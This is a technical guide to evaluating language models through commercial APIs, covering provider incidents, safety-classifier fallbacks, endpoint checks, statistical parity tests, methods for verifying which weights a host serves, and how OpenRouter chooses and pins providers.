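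Anthropic has since developed tests that better distinguish working deployments from broken ones and said it would run quality tests continuously in production. It added a check for unexpected characters and replaced the approximate token search with an exact one, which is slightly less efficient.

Sonnet 4 scores from before 25 August are probably sound, because so few requests went to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, about 32 of the 198 questions in a GPQA-Diamond run would have been misrouted. Coding tests on the API in the following days are also suspect, since one stray character can break a program, as are any studies of how often Claude mixes languages. An evaluator might use Haiku 3.5 to grade other models' answers because it is cheap, in which case the third fault could have affected scores for other developers' models.

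### Claude Code in 2026

In spring 2026 users again complained that Claude had become worse, but this time the API was working properly. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model, mainly in Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

| Change | Dates (2026) | Models | Evaluations at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March–7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Claude Code runs that left the effort unset |
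| Earlier reasoning erased on every turn after an hour's pause | 26 March–10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Claude Code sessions with a long pause |
| New length limits in the system prompt | 16–20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | All Claude Code runs |

Anthropic lowered the default to reduce waiting times and announced the change within the product. The second change was a bug. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but the software kept clearing it on every later turn. Claude continued working without access to its reasons for earlier choices. Automated benchmarks rarely pause for an hour, so the bug was more likely to affect studies of people using Claude Code through a working day.

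The new system prompt told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and, in most cases, at most 100 words in its final response. Weeks of internal testing found no harm. Anthropic later ran a wider set of tests, removing the prompt's lines one at a time to measure their effects, and one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic gives no margin of error, but chance is a less likely explanation because the drop was similar in both models.

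An evaluator who called the API with a separate scaffold would have avoided all three problems. Anyone who ran a benchmark in Claude Code was testing the model together with a product that Anthropic could change at any time. Claude Code may also use more than one model. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) mentions users' reports that it passes some subtasks to the cheaper Haiku, and that they could see this only in detailed logs.

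### One closed model on several clouds

Anthropic aims for the same quality on every platform, but the chips it uses need different code, and the 2025 faults affected the platforms very differently. Smaller differences may persist even without an announced fault.

In 2026 a researcher informally tried to replicate an Anthropic example on Claude Opus 4.6. The model always answered the prompt correctly through Bedrock, but only about 70% of the time through Anthropic's API. Another researcher sent the prompt through OpenRouter, with Anthropic as the provider, and got stray tokens. One response began with "cliff" before the model started again and answered 67. The stray tokens did not appear when the researcher called Anthropic's API directly.

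These informal checks are weak evidence about benchmark scores. They used a prompt from an experiment that Anthropic had described as sensitive to sampling settings, and the first researcher thought the differences were fairly inconsequential. Nobody has established the cause. The requests may have reached different chips, or OpenRouter may have sent slightly different settings. Still, an evaluator studying rare behaviour in a closed model should not assume that two official routes are interchangeable.

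### Incidents at OpenAI

In October 2025, OpenAI investigated complaints about Codex, its coding agent. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the company found several small faults but no single large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so OpenAI removed it. A bug in constrained sampling, which blocks tokens that would break a required format, made the model switch languages mid-sentence in less than 0.25% of sessions. Accuracy also fell when Codex summarised a long conversation several times.

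The engineers also compared the exact tokens successive versions of the API had sent to the model over several months. They found two extra newline characters around the tool description and concluded that they were harmless. An outside evaluator could not have made this comparison, because customers see their own request but not the final text the model reads.

Public incident records are much less informative. Pingoru's *GPT5.5 Performance Degradation* (2026), a copy of an OpenAI status report, says only that some users found GPT-5.5 worse from 15 May and that OpenAI applied a fix. IsDown's *Unexpected GPT-5.6 Terra responses* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Terra returned incomplete, malformed or unexpected responses for about ten and a half hours on 14 August, including through the API. Neither record gives the share of requests affected, so an evaluator who ran a test on those days would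 have to repeat it.

Later that August, ChatGPT gave some users a weaker model than the one they had chosen. Users in *Why is GPT-5.6 failing long-context tasks?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, report that OpenAI acknowledged and fixed a fault that had moved about 3% of Pro and Thinking turns to GPT-5.5-mini. One user in another thread, *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch* (2026), had found the substitution in the server's metadata, which listed both the requested model and the one that answered. The on-screen label still read "5.6 Sol used", according to a user in *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* (2026). These reports concern ChatGPT, so they matter mainly to evaluators who test models through the chat product.

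### Filters and substitute models

Developers sometimes substitute one model for another deliberately. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests, mainly in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. If a classifier flags a request, Fable either refuses it or hands it to a less capable Claude model. This handover is on by default in Anthropic's apps, but API customers have to opt in.

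On the API, a refusal looks like a normal response. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that it has an HTTP success code, the stop reason "refusal", and often no text. Inspect normally scores such a response as zero, like a wrong answer. An option described in UK AISI's *Fallbacks* makes Inspect report an error instead.

How flagged requests are handled can change a score more than any of the faults above. Vals AI, which tests models on public and private benchmarks, published two sets of scores for the Fable models, one counting the substitute's answers normally and the other counting them as failures. The figures for Fable 5 come from *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, and those for its successor come from Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). The last column is calculated from the published numbers.

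| Model and benchmark | Substitute's answers counted | Counted as failures | Only tasks without a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, GPQA-Diamond | 93.2% | 55.6% | 89% to 100% |
| Fable 5.1, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.0% | 79.0% | 86.5% |
| Fable 5.1, SRE Bench | 22.9% | 10.7% | 41.8% |

On GPQA-Diamond, the choice moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th. On SRE Bench, a substitute helped with 195 of the 262 tasks, and Fable 5.1 solved 28 of the other 67 (41.8%) by itself. The flagged tasks may have been harder, so 41.8% does not show what the model would score without the filter. A customer gets a score of 22.9% with the fallback turned on and 10.7% if every flagged task fails. None of these three scores measures Fable's own ability on the whole test.

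A filter can also block an ordinary evaluation prompt. One of Anthropic's refusal categories covers requests to reproduce the model's internal reasoning in its response, and a prompt that tells the model to fill in a "reasoning" section before answering can trigger it. Anthropic recommends no substitute model for these refusals, so the evaluator has to reword the prompt.

In agent tasks, one flagged step can affect all the later ones, because after a handover Anthropic remembers for about an hour which model answered and normally sends the rest of the conversation straight to it. Inspect's fallback setting works only on Anthropic's own API. On Bedrock, Vertex AI and Azure, and in batch mode, Inspect gives a warning and ignores the setting. The same evaluation could therefore produce a mixture of two models' answers on Anthropic's API and a series of refusals on Bedrock.

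OpenAI has used both methods. In Codex, it sent suspicious cybersecurity requests for GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*. At first, the checks applied mostly to whole accounts, so an evaluator who ran a hacking benchmark might have received answers from GPT-5.2 on later, unrelated tests from the same account.

For its most cyber-capable models in the API, OpenAI instead returns an error or temporarily withdraws access. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* adds that customers with zero data retention also face checks on individual requests. Two evaluators could therefore get different results from the same model because one had negotiated stricter privacy terms.

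### Hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

At launch, Anthropic also made Fable 5's answers less useful when a request concerned developing frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure to train one, without showing customers when it did so. The model's system card, its official safety report, lists three possible methods, as quoted by Willison (2026): changing the prompt, altering the model's internal activity as it runs, and adding a small set of specially trained weights.

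Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but it could apply to most of the tasks in an evaluation of AI research skills. The model would have appeared less capable than it was, and the evaluator would have had no refusals to count because it would still have answered every question.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers objected within hours, and that Anthropic apologised and reversed the policy. Flagged requests would now go visibly to Opus 4.8, and the API would give a reason for each refusal. In a statement that Willison reproduces, Anthropic said it had hidden the limits because visible ones take longer to build, since users can probe them for weaknesses. Evaluations of Fable 5 on AI research tasks from its first days are still worth rerunning.

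### What stays fixed behind a model name

Anthropic promises not to change the weights behind a model ID such as claude-opus-4-6. But *Model IDs and versioning* states that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change, and that this occasionally alters the model's behaviour slightly. The misrouting and the token-selection fault of 2025 were both in those parts of the system, so an evaluator could have used the right model ID and still received faulty answers.

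Developers can also change a model's filters without changing its name, as Anthropic did in August 2026 when it adjusted Fable 5's biology classifier. At launch, Opus 4.8 was the substitute for flagged biology requests, but Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* names Opus 5. A stronger substitute can raise a score that combines both models' answers, even if Fable 5's own answers stay the same.

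Some API names, such as gpt-5.2-chat-latest, indicate that the model behind them may change. OpenAI updated that model in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026). An evaluator who recorded only the name could not tell a reader which version produced the score.

### Do developers lower quality under load?

Users often suspect that developers serve a worse model at busy times to save money. In its 2025 postmortem, Anthropic said it never reduces quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load". In April 2026 it said more broadly that it never intentionally degrades its models. The hidden limits on Fable 5 are hard to reconcile with the 2026 statement, though they depended on the subject of a request rather than server load.

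The narrower statement may well be true, and the known faults are consistent with it. But it covers only Anthropic's intentions, and the company's efforts to use its hardware efficiently did accidentally lower quality. The worst of the misrouting followed a change in how the company balanced load, and the token-selection fault came from a shortcut to save time.

An outsider can partly test the claim by running the same questions at busy and quiet times. Four runs of GPQA-Diamond at each time should be enough to detect a switch to a much weaker model. But if 16% of requests went to servers where accuracy was 10 points lower, the score would fall by only 1.6 points, and the evaluator would need about 24 runs at each time for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. The worst of Anthropic's misrouting might have ended before the evaluator finished those runs.

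Even a clear drop in performance would not reveal its cause. With an open-weight model, an evaluator can run the official weights elsewhere and see whether the problem disappears. Nobody outside the developer and its partners can do this with a closed model, or see which chip and software version handled a request. Evaluators can detect a declared substitution if the response includes the name of the model that answered, but this relies on the developer's records. Otherwise, they can only collect symptoms, such as stray characters, unusually short reasoning or a change in how an agent works, and ask the developer to explain them.

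## Checking an endpoint before the evaluation

For less than $40, an evaluator can find out whether an endpoint applies the requested settings, cuts off long answers, corrupts tool calls or scores far below the published figure. It makes sense to run the cheapest checks first, because a score is not worth paying for if the endpoint doesn't apply the reasoning effort setting. The costs below assume host A's prices from the earlier example, $1 per million input tokens and $4 per million output tokens.

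| Step | What the evaluator sends | Faults it can expose | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Settings | About 100 requests with different settings | Ignored reasoning effort, temperature or system message | $1 |
| 2. Limits | A few very long prompts and requests for very long answers | Low output limits, dropped input | $1 |
| 3. Tool calls | 300 requests with known correct calls | Wrong parser or template, malformed arguments | $1 |
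| 4. Published score | Four runs of GPQA-Diamond | Truncated reasoning, large losses of accuracy | $32 |
| 5. Reference deployment | Ten runs on the endpoint and ten on the evaluator's own copy | Smaller losses | $80 plus GPU rental |

If a setting works, changing it should change the output. A request for a long story with an output limit of 50 tokens should stop at 50 tokens, with the finish reason "length". Ten hard questions should produce clearly more reasoning tokens at high reasoning effort than at low. On Azure in August 2025, the two counts would have been about the same, because every request ran at medium effort. The evaluator can test the system message by using it to tell the model to end every reply with an unusual word.

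To test whether an endpoint applies the temperature setting, the evaluator can ask 20 times for the first sentence of a story. The sentences should be nearly identical at temperature 0 and varied at 1. Questions with one-word answers don't work as well because some models' answers hardly vary even at temperature 1. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked Qwen3-Max 30 times at temperature 1 for a random number between 1 and 100, and it answered 42 every time. Bruckner also asked providers to turn reasoning off, and 14 combinations of model and provider sometimes left it on. A setting that works once may fail later, so each check needs several attempts.

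An evaluator can test an endpoint's output limit by asking the model to write out every number from 1 to 10,000, which needs at least 20,000 output tokens. If the response stops at exactly 16,384 tokens, the endpoint has a limit there. If the model ends its response early by itself, the finish reason should be "stop", and the evaluator can try a hard mathematics problem instead. The evaluator can test the input limit by hiding code words at the start, middle and end of a 200,000-token prompt and asking for all three. If the first is missing and the reported input token count is too low, the provider has probably dropped the beginning of the prompt.

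Each request used to test tool calls should have one clearly correct response, such as a call to a clock tool with the city "Lima", or no call at all. OpenAI publishes a compatibility test of this kind for gpt-oss, as Willison notes. The test needs many requests because even rare failures add up in long tasks. If n calls all succeed, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n, so ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes about 300 calls without a failure.

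An evaluator can check an endpoint by running a benchmark on it and comparing the result with the developer's published score. GPQA-Diamond is a good choice because, according to Epoch AI, developers' scores on it match those from independent runs. The evaluator has to copy the developer's temperature, reasoning effort and output limit, or a low score could come from the settings. A matching score doesn't rule out quantization. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran five models and their FP8-quantized copies on four benchmarks, and most of the scores were close. On the general knowledge test MMLU, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% and its FP8 copy scored 77.8%.

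### Why the same prompt gives different text at temperature zero

Comparing each endpoint's responses word for word with a stored set of correct ones is simpler but fails even at temperature 0, where the model should always pick the most likely token.

The first reason is that rounding makes a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

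The order varies mainly because the software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes. A batch is the group of requests that a server processes together, so the result depends on how many other customers are using the server. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed can't remove this variation. People often attribute it to a GPU's many cores finishing at unpredictable times, but Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that this is not the main cause. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result each time.

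Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City", and the texts diverged further. When the lab used GPU programs that always add numbers in the same order, all 1,000 responses were identical.

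These programs are slower. In a test on a smaller model, generating 1,000 responses took 42 seconds with them instead of 26. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a server's throughput fell by 56% when a single request in the batch needed them. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that serving software has begun to offer these programs. An evaluator can therefore use them on a private copy of the model, but a commercial host has little reason to. Even if both used them, different GPUs or engine versions could still add numbers in different orders. When Cai and colleagues compared API services with a local copy on 100 prompts at temperature 0, the outputs never matched exactly.

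The same noise affects runs above temperature 0. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that it matters most for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and is negligible near 0 or 1. An evaluator therefore has to compare distributions over many runs, for example by average score or by how often each answer appears.

### The Kimi Vendor Verifier

Moonshot AI released the Kimi Vendor Verifier, a ready-made set of checks, with its Kimi K2.6 model in April 2026. The verifier extends the company's earlier test of tool calls. The scores in the table are for Moonshot's own API.

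| Check | What it tests | Fault it is meant to expose | Official score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-verification | Whether the API enforces the rules for temperature, top_p and other parameters | Wrong sampling settings | Every test must pass |
| OCRBench | Reading text in images | Broken image input | 91.0% |
| MMMU Pro | Questions about many kinds of images | Errors in preparing images for the model | 78.8% |
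| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics with long answers | Cache bugs and losses from quantization | 98.4% |
| K2VV ToolCall | When the model calls tools, and whether the calls are valid | Tool errors that build up in agent tasks | Published separately |
| SWE-Bench | Repairing real software as an agent | Faults that affect a complete agent task | Not listed |

OCRBench takes only five minutes, so it can catch a broken image service before the longer tests start. Moonshot AI needed about 15 hours to run the whole set in sequence on two servers, each with eight NVIDIA H20 GPUs. That is 240 GPU-hours, which is reasonable for a host launching a model but a lot for an evaluator with one small test to run. Outsiders also can't run the whole set, because Moonshot has not released the SWE-Bench check, which needs a special environment for running code.

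AIME is good at detecting faults, although a test on which a model scores 98.4% is nearly useless for ranking the best models. Moonshot averages 32 runs of 30 questions, so about 945 of the 960 answers are correct, and the standard error is at most 0.4 points. A host that cut off even 3% of the answers would be easy to notice. On a test where the model scored 50%, the standard error for the same number of answers could be up to 1.6 points.

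The scores are useful only for checking the same model with the same settings. For example, a check on AIME needs the same limit of 98,304 output tokens that Moonshot used, and a check of Kimi K3 needs K3's own scores. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so they can run the checks before customers arrive. This could reduce the faults that are common just after a release.

### Building a reference deployment

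A published score depends on the developer's prompts and scoring. Evaluators can run the official weights themselves to find out how the model should perform with their own prompts and scoring. They should start from the setup the developer or the engine's maintainers recommend, keep the precision of the published weights, and use the reasoning and tool-call parsers made for that model.

The evaluator should also check the reference by reproducing a published score on it and reading a few complete prompts after the chat template has formatted them. If the reference has the wrong template, a correct endpoint will look faulty.

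Once the reference works, the evaluator should leave it unchanged and record everything needed to rebuild it. Artificial Analysis publishes such a record for each model in its accuracy index. The table shows the record for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

| Item | Recorded value |
|---|---|
| Hardware | Four NVIDIA GB200 GPUs, with the model split across all four |
| Engine | vLLM 0.31.0, in a software image identified by its hash |
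| GPU software | CUDA 13.0 |
| Weights | Revision 1bae0e1 on Hugging Face |
| Precision | MXFP4 and FP8 weights, FP8 key-value cache |
| Context window | 458,752 tokens |
| Speculative decoding | Off |
| Parsers | The DeepSeek V4.1 parsers for reasoning and tool calls |
| Request settings | Temperature 1.0, top_p 1.0, maximum reasoning effort, earlier reasoning passed back |

The hash matters because maintainers can replace a software image without changing its name. For Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis records only the image's name, so someone who repeats the setup later might get different software. Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check, should not change the output distribution, but it adds code that could contain bugs. Artificial Analysis turned it off for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3 and left it on for GLM-5.3.

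Two careful deployments of the same model can still produce different outputs. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) ran the same Qwen3 weights at the same precision on two inference engines, vLLM and Hugging Face's software. Switching engines changed the outputs at least as much as storing vLLM's key-value cache in 8 bits did. An evaluator who can afford it should therefore build a second reference on another engine to learn how large a difference to expect between two honest deployments.

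For a closed model, the first-party API has to serve as the reference. That API can change, so the evaluator should send the same questions to it and to the endpoint being checked over the same days.

### A parity test

Suppose an evaluator runs a benchmark ten times on the reference and ten times on an endpoint. The reference averages 40% and the endpoint 37%. In both cases, the scores of the individual runs have a standard deviation of 2 points. The standard error of the difference is

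√(2²/10 + 2²/10) = √0.8 ≈ 0.89 points.

The difference of 3 points is therefore about 3.4 standard errors. With ten runs on each side, a difference of more than 2.1 standard errors is statistically significant at the 95% level (from Student's t-distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in the standard deviations), so the endpoint almost certainly scores lower than the reference on these questions. The 95% confidence interval for the loss is 3 ± 1.9, or 1.1 to 4.9 points.

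With only two runs on each side, the standard error would be √(2²/2 + 2²/2) = 2 points, so the same 3-point difference would be only 1.5 standard errors. The threshold for significance would also rise to 4.3 standard errors, because two runs give a poor estimate of how much scores vary. The confidence interval would stretch from −5.6 to 11.6 points. With this standard deviation, a 3-point difference would be significant only with at least five runs on each side.

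### Why "no significant difference" is not a pass

The two-run test found no significant difference, but the endpoint could still be 11 points worse than the reference. If evaluators accepted every endpoint that showed no significant difference, they would accept more endpoints by testing less thoroughly.

A better rule is to set the largest tolerable loss (the margin) in advance and accept the endpoint only if the whole confidence interval for the loss lies below it. The table uses a margin of 2 points and, again, a standard deviation of 2 points.

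| Measured loss | Runs on each side | 95% confidence interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 points | 10 | 1.1 to 4.9 | Reject: there is a real loss, and it may well exceed 2 points |
| 3.0 points | 2 | −5.6 to 11.6 | Undecided |
| 0.5 points | 10 | −1.4 to 2.4 | Undecided |
| 0.5 points | 20 | −0.8 to 1.8 | Accept |
| 0.5 points | 200 | 0.1 to 0.9 | Accept, although the loss is statistically significant |

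The margin should depend on the purpose of the evaluation. If two models are likely to differ by 10 points, a 2-point loss at one host won't change their order. If they are likely to differ by 2 points, the margin has to be much smaller, which requires more runs. An endpoint identical to the reference needs about 17 runs on each side for an 80% chance of passing with a 2-point margin, and about 64 with a 1-point margin. The evaluator has to set the margin before seeing the results, because it is easy to justify a 2.4-point loss afterwards.

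Karvonen and colleagues suggest another way to set a margin. The evaluator makes a small change to the reference, such as storing its cache in 8 bits, and measures the effect. An endpoint passes if it differs from the original reference by no more than this. The method suits evaluators who don't know how many points they can accept losing but can name a change they would accept.

### Testing which weights an API serves

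A parity test can miss a change that doesn't affect the score. Several statistical tests instead compare text generated by the endpoint with text generated from the official weights.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, set out the basic approach. They collected about ten completions of each of 25 prompts from both sources and counted how often two completions had the same token in the same position. Their measure of distance is

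average agreement between two reference completions + average agreement between two endpoint completions − 2 × average agreement between one of each.

If all three averages are 30%, the distance is zero. If mixed pairs agree 25% of the time but the other two averages stay the same, the distance is 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.10. To see whether chance could explain a distance that large, the evaluator can shuffle the completions between the two groups many times and recalculate the distance each time.

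In summer 2024, the test flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models, for less than $1 per audit. The providers have probably changed those endpoints since, so the result is mainly of historical interest. A large distance doesn't necessarily mean worse answers. On a coding test, differences in distance accounted for only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gaps.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one completion per prompt from the endpoint. A local copy of the model generates 100 more, and the test ranks the endpoint's completion among them by how unlikely its words are. If both run the same model, the ranks should spread evenly from lowest to highest. This test is less sensitive to trivial differences than Gao and colleagues' test. When one endpoint left out the space at the start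 of each response, Gao and colleagues' test flagged it, but the rank test did not.

Token-DiFR, a method from Karvonen and colleagues, feeds the endpoint's response into a local copy of the model and checks, at each position, which token the copy would have generated after the same preceding text. One early difference therefore doesn't spoil the rest of the comparison, as it can when comparing two separately generated texts. A correct endpoint matches the copy on more than 98% of tokens, and where it differs, its token is usually almost as likely as the copy's. The method works with any host of an open-weight model at temperature 0, but at higher temperatures the evaluator also needs to know the seed and how the host uses it.

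In November 2025 they used it to check five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B, with about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's responses were close to the 16-bit reference. SiliconFlow, which advertised FP8, differed from the reference about as much as an FP8 copy did. Cerebras, DeepInfra and Hyperbolic differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat template, which probably explains much of their difference.

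Models asked for a random number, colour or city have strong and distinctive preferences, such as Qwen3-Max's constant 42, so Bruckner uses one-word answers to identify them. Bruckner measured 165 models on OpenRouter for about $34 in total. In 10 of 34 comparisons of the same model at two providers, the answers differed more than they did for the most similar 5% of pairs of different models. The method requires the model to answer without reasoning, which rules out many current models.

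Two other methods detect changes over time. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitors the probabilities an endpoint reports for its tokens. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts on which the two most likely first tokens are almost tied, so that the answer varies even at temperature 0. A tiny change to the model can break the tie. To find these prompts, they send random inputs three times each and keep those that give more than one answer, which takes fewer than 1,500 requests on most production APIs. Neither method can show whether the endpoint was correct at the start.

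| Method | What it needs | What it detects | How a provider could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | About 250 completions each from the endpoint and a reference | A median of 77% of altered copies, mostly quantized or watermarked | Use an altered copy for only some requests |
| Zhu and colleagues | 100 completions from the endpoint and 100 local ones per prompt | Many 4-bit copies, but not 8-bit copies reliably | Send prompts likely to give unusual ranks to the correct model |
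| Karvonen and colleagues | A local copy, and the seed above temperature 0 | 4-bit weights within about 300 tokens, an 8-bit cache within 1,000 to 5,000 | Run the correct model only at temperature 0 |
| Bruckner | About 240 one-word answers and a trusted reference | Different models, with an error rate of 9.5% in each direction | Recognise the published prompts, unless the evaluator rewords them |
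| *Log Probability Tracking* | Token probabilities, which 23% of reachable OpenRouter endpoints return | Changes as small as one step of extra training | Stop returning the probabilities |
| Chauvin and colleagues | An earlier measurement of the same endpoint | Small changes, at a thirtieth of the cost of earlier text-only methods | Make the change before the first measurement |

Cai and colleagues tried the first of these evasions against Gao and colleagues' test. When only 20% of the responses came from an 8-bit copy, the test flagged the provider no more often than it would have flagged an honest one.

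A check can also flag endpoints that run the correct model. Suppose 5 of 100 endpoints run the wrong model, and an evaluator tests all of them with Bruckner's full set of questions, which misses 7.3% of wrong models and flags 7.3% of correct ones. The test would flag about 5 endpoints running the wrong model and about 7 running the correct one. A flag is therefore a reason to look for an outdated template or a missing space before accusing the host of fraud.

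An evaluator who has already built a reference deployment should probably use Karvonen and colleagues' method, because it needs little text and can detect 8-bit changes. For a closed model, Bruckner's method is an option if the model can answer without reasoning.

Some recent NVIDIA GPUs could give stronger evidence, because they can run a model in a protected area and produce a signed record of the software and weights. Cai and colleagues found that running a model this way reduced throughput by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests. However, the host has to offer this feature, and a signed record doesn't rule out faults in the engine.

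### What a pass leaves unknown

A pass applies only to the kinds of request in the test. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used Gao and colleagues' test on unofficial API services, notes that equality on the tested samples does not certify that a service is faithful. An endpoint could match the reference on short English texts and still have a broken tool parser or refuse more requests. The test prompts should therefore resemble those in the real evaluation in length, language and use of tools.

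A check can also miss rare faults. When Anthropic's router misdirected 0.8% of requests in August 2025, a check with 100 requests would have had a 45% chance of sending none of them to the faulty servers.

The provider may also change the endpoint after the check. Repeating the first three steps at the start, middle and end of the evaluation costs a few dollars and can reveal a new limit or parser. Between these repeats, Chauvin and colleagues' near-tied prompts can detect subtler changes, though a detected change may only mean that the host has moved to different GPUs.

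Finally, a host could recognise well-known test questions and send them to a better copy of the model. Cai and colleagues describe this as a possible attack but don't report catching a host doing it. To check for it, an evaluator can write new questions and run both sets on the endpoint and the reference. If the endpoint matches the reference on the well-known questions but scores lower on the new ones, the host may be treating the well-known ones differently.

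With an open-weight model, the evaluator can also check the responses from the evaluation itself. After the run, the evaluator can use a local copy of the model to calculate how likely each token in a sample of responses was. If the endpoint ran the same model with the same settings, the average should be close to the average for the copy's own responses to the same prompts. Karvonen and colleagues found that, to detect some faults, this check needs five to ten times as much text as their main method, and that a dishonest host can evade it by adjusting the temperature. But it needs no seed, and it covers the responses that produced the score.

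## Running the evaluation and reporting the provider

Suppose an evaluator tests a model with its usual prompt on Monday and with a new prompt on Tuesday, both through an aggregator. If the aggregator uses a different mix of hosts on the two days, any difference between the hosts will look like an effect of the prompt. Testing on more questions doesn't solve this, because the mix still differs between the two days.

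### How an aggregator chooses a host

OpenRouter chooses a provider at random, favouring those that have recently been cheap, fast and reliable. Providers far behind the best still get a small share of the traffic so that OpenRouter can detect any improvement. An evaluation's requests can therefore reach a bad endpoint even after OpenRouter has identified it as bad. The shares change within minutes, and a provider with far more errors than the others gets no traffic until it recovers.

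OpenRouter also changes its rule for choosing hosts. In October 2026 it chose among the cheapest stable hosts with probability proportional to the inverse square of price, so a host charging $1 was nine times as likely to get a request as one charging $3. By late November it had switched to the current method. The same code could therefore reach a different mix of hosts in October than in late November, even if no host had changed anything.

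Suppose a model scores 80% on a good host and 64% on a faulty one, whether it gets the old prompt or the new one. An evaluator tests the old prompt on Monday, when the faulty host gets 10% of the requests, and it scores 78.4%. On Tuesday the good host runs short of capacity, so half the requests go to the faulty one, and the new prompt scores 72%. With 200 answers a day, the standard error of this 6.4-point gap is about 4.3 points, and the evaluator would probably attribute the gap to chance. With 10,000 answers a day, the standard error is 0.6 points, and the evaluator would be almost certain that the new prompt is worse.

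The request can also affect which host OpenRouter chooses. If a request includes tools, OpenRouter prefers providers that support them, and if it sets an output limit, OpenRouter uses only providers that allow a response of that length. Tests of a model with and without tools may therefore run on different groups of hosts, even if both tests run at the same time.

Repeated runs may not sample the hosts independently either. OpenRouter's *Prompt Caching* explains that requests with the same opening messages go back to the provider that has them in its cache, until an hour passes without a request. Eight repeats of a long question can therefore all reach the same host, and a fault there would affect all eight. This often doesn't happen with short questions, because many providers cache only prompts above a minimum length.

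### Routing by quality

Since March 2026, OpenRouter has used an extra routing step, Auto Exacto, for requests that include tools. It moves providers down the list if they are slow, return malformed tool calls or do badly on two benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond and the airline tasks of Tau². *Auto Exacto* (Oliva, 2026) reports that the share of faulty tool calls fell by 88% for GLM-5 and from 5.6% to 3.5% for gpt-oss-120b. DeepSeek V3.2's score on the airline tasks rose from 69% to 74%. Oliva works for OpenRouter, and the figures cover only about two days, but chance is unlikely to explain an 88% drop on a busy service.

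Auto Exacto probably helps someone who would otherwise use the default routing, but it is not a substitute for choosing a host. According to OpenRouter's *Auto Exacto*, a host drops down the list for poor benchmark results only if its score is more than two standard deviations below a baseline. If the standard deviation is 5 points, a host can score 9 points below the baseline and keep its place. The baseline is the median score of the model's endpoints during roughly the first three weeks of testing. Hosting faults are most common in those weeks if the model is new, so a bug that most hosts share would lower the baseline.

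The benchmark scores also react slowly, because they cover a rolling window of 32 days. If an endpoint's score fell by 20 points four days ago, its average has fallen by only 2.5 points, assuming OpenRouter tests it equally often throughout the window. The check on tool calls is much faster, but it tests only whether a call has the right form. Auto Exacto can also switch hosts in the middle of an agent task, so that one copy of the model continues the work of another.

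OpenRouter fixes the endpoint and disables fallback in its own benchmark runs, so each score comes from one endpoint. Other evaluators should do the same.

### Pinning one endpoint

On OpenRouter, an evaluator can pin an endpoint by adding these settings to every request:

```
"provider": {
  "order": ["deepinfra/fp8"],
  "allow_fallbacks": false,
  "require_parameters": true
}
```

The first line names the endpoint, the second stops OpenRouter from trying another public provider if that endpoint fails, and the third rejects an endpoint that doesn't support all the request's parameters. Several similar settings look like a pin but still allow a switch:

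| Setting | What can still happen |
|---|---|
| `order` with one endpoint, fallbacks allowed | Another provider answers when the first one fails |
| `allow_fallbacks: false` without `order` | Each request goes to whichever provider ranks first at that moment |
| `only` with two providers | OpenRouter chooses between them for each request |
| `order` with `google-vertex`, fallbacks off | Any of Google's regions may answer |
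| `quantizations: ["fp8"]` | Any host that lists its precision as FP8 may answer |

Evaluators can copy the full endpoint name from the model's page. The name can include a precision, region and service tier. The precision filter can exclude 4-bit copies, but Oliva found that quantization alone had no measurable effect on tool calls and attributes most of the variation to faulty parsers.

If a pinned endpoint is down, the evaluator gets an error instead of an answer from another host. This is less convenient, but the problem is visible and the evaluator can wait and retry.

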